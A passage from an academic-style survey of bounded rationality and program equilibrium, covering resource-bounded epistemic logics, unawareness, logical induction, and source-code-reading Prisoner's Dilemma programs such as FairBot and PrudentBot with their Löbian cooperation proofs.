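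Later logics keep the idea that reasoning takes steps and add other limits. *Memory Management in Resource-Bounded Agents* (2019) puts time stamps on beliefs, though its agents are still omniscient about their background knowledge. Solaki (2019), in *A dynamic epistemic logic for resource-bounded agents*, drew on experiments about how well people reason. In her logic, applying a rule of inference changes the agent's cognitive capacity. Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge on a Budget*, specify the resources needed to obtain each piece of evidence, which separates what an agent could observe in principle from what it can observe with the resources it has. Their logic limits observations, whereas Ann's difficulty with chess is that she lacks the resources to make the deductions.

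### Unawareness and probability zero

People also miss conclusions because a relevant possibility has never occurred to them. S5 cannot represent this. Its negative introspection axiom implies that someone who doesn't know there will be a lawsuit knows that they don't know it, which they can hardly do without having thought of lawsuits.

Schipper's *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility* (2009), which he gave at LOFT9, shows how a person's choices can reveal whether she is unaware of an event or believes it has probability zero. The paper quotes a referee's report that suggested unawareness is "nothing but another name for 0-probability belief". Ann is buying a firm that may later face a costly lawsuit, and the seller offers three contracts that differ only in the small print. The table gives Ann's payoffs.

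| | Lawsuit | No lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Contract 1: Ann is liable | 80 | 100 |
| Contract 2: the seller is liable | 100 | 100 |
| Contract 3: the seller is liable, but Ann pays extra if there is no lawsuit | 100 | 80 |

Let *q* be the probability that Ann gives to the lawsuit, and suppose she cares only about her average payoff. Contract 1 is worth 100 − 20*q* to her, contract 2 is worth 100, and contract 3 is worth 80 + 20*q*. Contracts 1 and 2 are worth the same only if *q* = 0, and contracts 2 and 3 only if *q* = 1, so no value of *q* makes her indifferent among all three. But if Ann has missed the clauses and never thought about a lawsuit, she sees three identical contracts worth 100 each and doesn't mind which one she signs.

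In decision theory, an event is "null" for a person if changing what an option pays in that event never affects their choice. An event with probability zero is null, but its negation is not. Schipper proved that, in his model, a person is unaware of an event exactly when both the event and its negation are null. The model has several sets of possible states, some with a richer vocabulary than others. Ann's current set has a single state in which the question of a lawsuit doesn't arise. Schipper needed several sets because Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini had proved in 1998 that using one ordinary set of states would rule out unawareness.

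Schipper accepts the objection that offering someone the three contracts may make them read the small print, and compares this to a person learning of new risks by reading an insurance contract. But he argues that choices can still be informative even if the options change what people are aware of. Ann might prefer *f* to *g* and *g* to *h*, then notice something in *h* and prefer it to *f*. An observer of this cycle can conclude that she had been unaware of something, though not what it was. Testing the whole theory would be harder because it would require making people unaware of things again, and Schipper doubts that anyone could design such an experiment.

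*Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) applies the distinction between ruling out a possibility and being unaware of it to a principal who deals with an agent of unknown type. A question such as "Have you considered that the agent might be of this type?" contains no information. It shouldn't affect a principal who is certain the agent is not of that type, but it can change the mind of one who had never thought of it.

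Schipper's buyer still reasons perfectly about everything she has thought of. A chess player is aware of every legal move, so unawareness cannot explain why she doesn't know the best one.

### Strategies with limited memory

*Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium*, which Chen (2010) also presented at LOFT9, is about players who prefer simple strategies. Its main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players cooperates or defects. Both get 2 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets −1. The players repeat the game forever and care about their average payoff.

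Each player chooses a machine to play for them. A machine has a finite number of states, each of which specifies a move, and the opponent's latest move determines which state comes next. The number of states measures how much the machine has to remember. The "grim trigger" strategy, which cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects forever, needs two states. If Ann and Bob both use it, each averages 2. This is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who defected would get 3 once and then at most 0 in each later round.

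Ariel Rubinstein had proposed that players simplify their machines whenever this doesn't lower their payoff. Ann could then replace grim trigger with a one-state machine that always cooperates, because Bob never defects and she never uses her second state. But Bob could now defect every time and average 3. So no pair of machines that cooperates forever is an equilibrium in Rubinstein's sense.

Chen's players look one step further ahead. A lean equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which no player can switch to a simpler machine and still leave a Nash equilibrium. Grim trigger against grim trigger is lean. Grim trigger has two states, so the only simpler machines are the two with one state, which always defect or always cooperate. If Ann always defects, her average payoff falls from 2 to 0. If she always cooperates, Bob gains by defecting. Neither change leaves a Nash equilibrium.

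A small case of another of Chen's examples shows that lean equilibria can give players very different payoffs. Ann always cooperates, while Bob alternates between cooperating and defecting, so she averages 0.5 and he averages 2.5. Each machine has one state for odd rounds, one for even rounds, and a punishment state, which Chen leaves out of the count here. Ann makes the same move in odd and even rounds, so she could merge those two states without immediately lowering her payoff. But her machine could not then distinguish Bob's agreed defections from extra ones, and he could defect in every round.

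A lean equilibrium need not involve cooperation. Two machines that always defect also form one, since each has only one state and neither player can gain by changing machines. Chen proved that, under mild conditions, one can get from any Nash equilibrium to a lean equilibrium that is no more complex.

The machines have limited memory, but the players who choose them can compare every possible machine without effort. Chen repeats Rubinstein's suggestion that institutions and human abilities tend to lose parts they don't need, which would happen without anyone calculating. That fits Rubinstein's equilibrium better than Chen's, because gradual decay doesn't involve anticipating how other players will respond.

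### Logical induction

Ann can't use any of these models to decide how confident to be about an opening before she has worked everything out. Mathematicians make such judgements all the time. Yitang Zhang's bound on the gaps between primes, for instance, made it seem more likely that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, but didn't prove it. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this kind of confidence, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, and a statement can't be more probable than what it implies. A perfect probabilistic reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

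Garrabrant and colleagues worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where agent foundations was a main subject, and presented the paper at TARK in 2017. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Each day the reasoner sets new prices, while a theorem prover slowly adds to the list of proved statements. Traders are programs that buy and sell at these prices and must run in polynomial time, a standard definition of efficient computation. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

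Suppose that each day the market offers a new claim that some digit of π is a 7, and that the digits are too distant for any efficient trader to predict. One claim in ten is true. If the price stayed at 30 cents, a trader could sell a share in every claim, collecting 30 cents each time and eventually paying out 10 cents on average. The profits would grow without limit, so a logical inductor's price has to approach 10 cents.

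The same kind of argument gives many other results. If a program can efficiently generate a series of theorems, the inductor learns to price each one near $1 when it appears, even if its proof takes far longer to find. An inductor can also handle statements about itself, such as "today's price for this statement is below 50 cents". A price clearly below 50 cents would make this statement true and attract buyers, while a higher price would make it false and attract sellers. Over time, the price of such statements approaches 50 cents.

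Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for any theorem prover of this sort. They cite the 2016 paper by Balbiani and colleagues only to contrast it with their own approach. Balbiani's logic has special symbols for knowledge and belief, and one can follow each inference. A logical inductor instead represents its beliefs through arithmetical statements about its own program, and Garrabrant and colleagues admit that how it updates is "not very transparent". A logical inductor is also a single reasoner, whereas the robots form beliefs about each other.

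The main weakness of logical induction is that its guarantees concern the long run. Prices violate the criterion only if they allow unlimited profits, so an inductor could set absurd prices for chess openings for a million days and still satisfy it. Garrabrant and colleagues add that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and has no method for choosing what to reason about. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory gives neither an upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do nor a useful estimate of how much computation a task needs. Garrabrant and colleagues defend the theory on the grounds that designers could compare practical methods with an ideal algorithm that behaves well in principle.

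Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, extended the approach from beliefs to decisions. Their agent keeps testing every efficiently computable hypothesis about which choices bring high rewards, and follows those whose recommended choices bring the predicted rewards. They also studied which strategies such agents can settle on when they play each other.

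*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) helps to explain why a logical inductor only approximates consistent probabilities. The paper considers probabilities for all the statements of arithmetic. If every true statement must have probability 1, no formula of arithmetic can define the probabilities, because it would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. The paper then considers a weaker requirement, that every provable statement must have probability 1. Formulas can define some probabilities that meet this requirement, but no program can compute them. Logical induction avoids this obstacle by not requiring consistency on any particular day. A program can compute each day's prices, but they become fully consistent only in the limit, which no program can compute.

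Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests using such prices in games between programs. A program that cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate has no estimate of how likely that is until it finds a proof. Logical induction could give it a degree of confidence before then.

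## Programs that read each other's code

Programs that cooperate only after proving something about their opponents come from work on the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Chen's players repeated the game forever and could punish a defection, but here they choose only once. The payoffs below, with Ann's first, differ from Chen's but have the same order:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
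| Ann cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ann defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, even though both prefer mutual cooperation. Each might promise to cooperate if the other does, but a player who can only choose a move cannot make it conditional in this way. A player who submits a program that reads the other's code can.

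### Cooperating with an exact copy

In 1988 J. V. Howard considered a version in which each player submits a computer program, and each program receives the other's text before choosing a move. In *Program equilibrium* (2011), van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge credit Howard with a short BASIC program that could recognise its own text. Moshe Tennenholtz developed the idea in 2004. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the larger game in which players choose programs to submit. Tennenholtz's example is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

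Suppose Bob submits this program. If Ann submits it too, both programs cooperate and she gets 3. If she submits anything else, Bob's program defects and she gets at most 1. Bob is in the same position, so neither gains by switching.

The comparison is too literal. If Ann adds a comment to her copy, the texts no longer match and both programs defect, even though the computer ignores comments when it runs a program. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, calls this equilibrium "highly fragile" for that reason. Howard had noticed that extra spaces have the same effect, and also raised the more philosophical objection that two players with the same program are effectively one individual, so perhaps they are not playing a Prisoner's Dilemma at all.

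### The LOFT paper

Ann cares about what Bob's program does, however he wrote it. But no general procedure can determine whether two arbitrary programs always behave alike. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge therefore restricted players to much simpler programs in the first version of *Program Equilibrium*, which they presented at LOFT in 2010. They took the idea from model checking, a technique for testing whether a system with finitely many states satisfies a logical formula.

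A strategy in their theory is a tree. Each branching point has a condition, called a guard. The player takes one branch if the guard is true and the "else" branch if it is false. Guards are formulas that can refer to any player's past, present or future moves, including those of the player using the strategy. The one-shot game has only one branching point, so a strategy is a rule of the form "cooperate if the guard is true, otherwise defect".

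An outcome consists of one path through each player's tree. It is coherent if the guards support every step on those paths (the LOFT version has "stable" instead of "coherent"). Suppose Ann's guard is "Bob cooperates" and Bob's is "Ann cooperates". One can test the four possible outcomes in turn:

| Ann | Bob | Ann's guard requires her to | Bob's guard requires him to | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
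| Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperate | Cooperate | Yes |
| Cooperates | Defects | Defect | Cooperate | No |
| Defects | Cooperates | Cooperate | Defect | No |
| Defects | Defects | Defect | Defect | Yes |

As with Tennenholtz's program, neither player ever cooperates while the other defects, but the wording no longer matters. The table would be the same if Bob wrote "it is not the case that Ann fails to cooperate".

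The drawback is that two outcomes are coherent. Other guards give any number from none to four. If Bob's guard is "Ann defects" while Ann's stays the same, none of the four outcomes is coherent, because she has to match his move and he has to do the opposite of hers. Both difficulties arise because the decisions depend on each other in a circle. Van der Hoek and colleagues proved that without such a circle, exactly one outcome is coherent, since the decisions can be settled one at a time. This covers repeated games in which guards refer only to earlier rounds. In general, checking whether a given outcome is coherent is quick, but deciding whether any coherent outcome exists is NP-complete, so no known method is efficient in every case.

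Coherence describes what a set of programs can do together, regardless of payoffs. One still needs program equilibrium to judge whether the players chose their programs well.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Another group took up the problem at an April 2013 workshop in Berkeley held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Garrabrant and colleagues later developed logical induction. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) cite the journal version of the LOFT paper, from the LOFT9 special issue, and describe it as an attempt to put mutual cooperation "on more stable footing". They object that many interesting cases have several solutions or none, so the approach does not give them an algorithm. The examples above show this. Van der Hoek and colleagues had pointed out that games can also have several Nash equilibria or none. That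 is a fair defence of coherence as a way to classify outcomes, but it does not solve the problem for a program, which has to make one move.

Barasz and colleagues used provability instead. Their program FairBot cooperates if Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. Arithmetic can describe programs because their code can be encoded as numbers. As long as Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, nobody can exploit FairBot, since it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

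When two FairBots play, it isn't obvious what happens, because each needs a proof that the other will cooperate. Let *A* mean "the first FairBot cooperates" and *B* "the second FairBot cooperates", and write □*A* for "Peano Arithmetic proves *A*". Peano Arithmetic can prove each of these lines:

1. □*A* → *B* and □*B* → *A*, by the definition of FairBot.
2. (□*A* ∧ □*B*) → (*A* ∧ *B*), by combining the two parts of line 1.
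3. □(*A* ∧ *B*) → (□*A* ∧ □*B*), because a proof of both statements gives a proof of each.
4. □(*A* ∧ *B*) → (*A* ∧ *B*), from lines 3 and 2.
5. *A* ∧ *B*, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

Löb's theorem, from 1955, states that if Peano Arithmetic proves □*P* → *P*, then it proves *P*. Since Peano Arithmetic proves *A* ∧ *B*, both FairBots find the proofs they need and cooperate.

The theorem is surprising, but its proof is short. Suppose Peano Arithmetic proves □*P* → *P*. There is a sentence *S* equivalent to "if *S* is provable, then *P*". If *S* is provable, then so is the statement that *S* is provable, and together these give a proof of *P*, so *P* is true by the assumption. Thus if *S* is provable, then *P*, which is what *S* states. This argument is a proof of *S* in Peano Arithmetic, and *P* follows.

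FairBot's condition is "I can prove that Bob cooperates", whereas the LOFT approach uses "Bob cooperates". Provability logic has a theorem that conditions of this form, with every reference to a move inside a □, have exactly one solution. Two FairBots cannot end up in mutual defection, which was coherent in the table because each defection supported the other.

The same change resolves the case with no coherent outcome. Suppose Ann's program cooperates if it can prove that Bob's program cooperates, and Bob's cooperates if it can prove that Ann's defects. If there were a proof that Ann's program defects, Bob's would cooperate. Peano Arithmetic could prove that Bob's program cooperates, so Ann's would cooperate too, contradicting the original proof. Bob's program therefore finds no proof and defects, and so does Ann's.

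FairBots can cooperate with each other even when they are written in different programming languages. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, getting a payoff of 3 when it could have had 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault. They compare such a program to a cold virus that "chooses" not to make its host sicker. Nobody would return the favour by infecting their friends.

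Their PrudentBot therefore cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. This second proof uses an additional axiom, that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, but Peano Arithmetic cannot rule out such a proof without assuming its own consistency. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with its own copy. No program, including PrudentBot, is the best against every opponent, since an opponent could cooperate with every program except that one.

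### Limited proofs and simulations

No one could run FairBot as defined, because a search for a proof that doesn't exist never ends. Critch limited the search to proofs of at most *k* characters. Two such programs cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough, though one might expect them to search up to the limit, find nothing and defect. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the programs would do, every one of them either gave the wrong answer or gave an invalid argument for the right one.

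The programs cooperate if *k* is large enough. Let *p*(*k*) mean that two FairBots with limit *k* cooperate. By the definition of the program, if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* characters, then *p*(*k*) is true. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited proofs, which implies that *p*(*k*) is true for every *k* above some threshold. The theorem doesn't give the size of the threshold. Critch also showed that any two programs, even if they are not copies, cooperate if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, provided that their proof limits are large enough and increase with the length of the opponent's code.

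In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), Critch, Dennis and Russell renamed the limited FairBot DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Its mirror image, CUPOD, cooperates unless it proves that the opponent defects. Against DefectBot, CUPOD cooperates if its proofs are limited to 10 characters, because no proof is that short. If the limit is a billion characters, about 200,000 pages, it finds a proof and defects.

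A program can also run its opponent's program instead of proving things about it. If both programs did only this, each would run the other forever. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld 2022) describes a solution that Oesterheld proposed in 2019. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. If two such programs play with ε at 0.1, the chain of simulations takes ten runs on average to reach one that cooperates outright, and all the others copy that move. An opponent that always defects gets 5 a tenth of the time and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.4, which is less than a cooperating opponent gets.

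Oesterheld then asked whether programs built on such different principles would cooperate with each other. His proof for FairBot and the simulating program takes three steps:

1. If Peano Arithmetic proves that the simulator cooperates, FairBot cooperates, by definition.
2. If FairBot cooperates, so does the simulator, which either cooperates outright or copies FairBot.
3. So if Peano Arithmetic proves that the simulator cooperates, it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic proves this, and both programs cooperate.

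He found the same for every pairing among these two programs and two others, a PrudentBot with a slightly relaxed second condition and a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. Tennenholtz's program cooperates with none of the four. Neither this note nor Critch's 2016 paper cites the LOFT paper, so the documented link between LOFT and this line of research is the discussion by Barasz and colleagues.

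### A machine-checked theory

Critch and colleagues had left open what happens when DUPOC plays CUPOD. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled this for a specific proof system and formalised the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They call the programs DupocBot and CupodBot, and give both the same limit. The argument relies on symmetry:

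1. The proof system has one symbol for "cooperate" and one for "defect". Its only axiom about them is that one stands for 0 and the other for 1, in either order. Exchanging the symbols throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length.
2. The same exchange turns each program into the other. The match is still DupocBot against CupodBot, but every move has become its opposite. This is possible only if the two programs make opposite moves.
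3. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit.

With the payoffs above, DupocBot gets 5 and CupodBot gets 0. The symmetry also implies that two CupodBots with a large limit both defect, even though each cooperates by default.

The outcomes of other matches depend on how hard it is to prove that a search fails. For example, a program might search for a proof, within limit *k*, that it will defect, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate and the proved statement would be false, so the search fails and the program defects. "This program defects" is therefore true but has no proof within the limit.

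PrudentBot runs into this difficulty because it has to prove that FairBot's search fails against DefectBot. Duclaux and colleagues studied a version of PrudentBot with the same proof-length limit for both of its conditions. If the required proof fits within the limit, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with its own copy. If not, all of them defect. Nobody knows whether the proof fits, and showing that it does would answer an open question about how briefly a formal system can prove that it has no short contradictions. Oesterheld's note ignores proof length, so its results for PrudentBot do not automatically apply to this version.

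### Objections

The most obvious objection is that players rarely see each other's true code. Barasz and colleagues themselves describe the perfectly reliable exchange of source code as artificial. Duclaux and colleagues considered players who can always switch to a program that makes a different move but looks the same to the opponent. They proved that if these players don't randomise over programs, program equilibria lead only to the Nash equilibria of the original game, which here means mutual defection. Partial information about a program is therefore useful only if it reveals something about how the program will act.

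Even full access may not help if the code is unreadable. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, point out that a neural network's millions of parameters are hard for another program to interpret. They instead write strategies as source code and have a language model read the opponent's code and revise its own. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had already tested language models in such games. This approach loses FairBot's guarantee against exploitation, because a language model's reading of the code is not a proof. Lin and colleagues also tested their method on coordination games and a cooperative foraging task, where players have less reason to deceive each other than in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

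Proof search as the theorems describe it is also too slow to be practical, because the programs try every string of characters in alphabetical order. Critch and colleagues expect their results to hold for theorem provers that search more efficiently. Oesterheld has argued that simulation needs less computation than proof search, but Critch and colleagues think a well-designed proof search could need even less.

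Program equilibrium makes cooperation possible but does not predict it. Two DefectBots are also in equilibrium, since neither player can gain by switching alone. Tennenholtz proved that the possible equilibrium payoffs are about as varied as in an infinitely repeated game. Oesterheld's compatibility result partly solves this problem, because players who want to cooperate need not agree on a program in advance. It doesn't help in games with several good outcomes, such as the choice between the café and the park, where Barasz and colleagues note that FairBot-like programs still face a problem of coordination or bargaining. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer have worked on a way around this called safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to a game that leave every player at least as well off, without anyone having to settle which equilibrium they would have played. They presented a paper on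 these improvements in 2025 at TARK, where Lance Fortnow had presented work on program equilibria in 2009.
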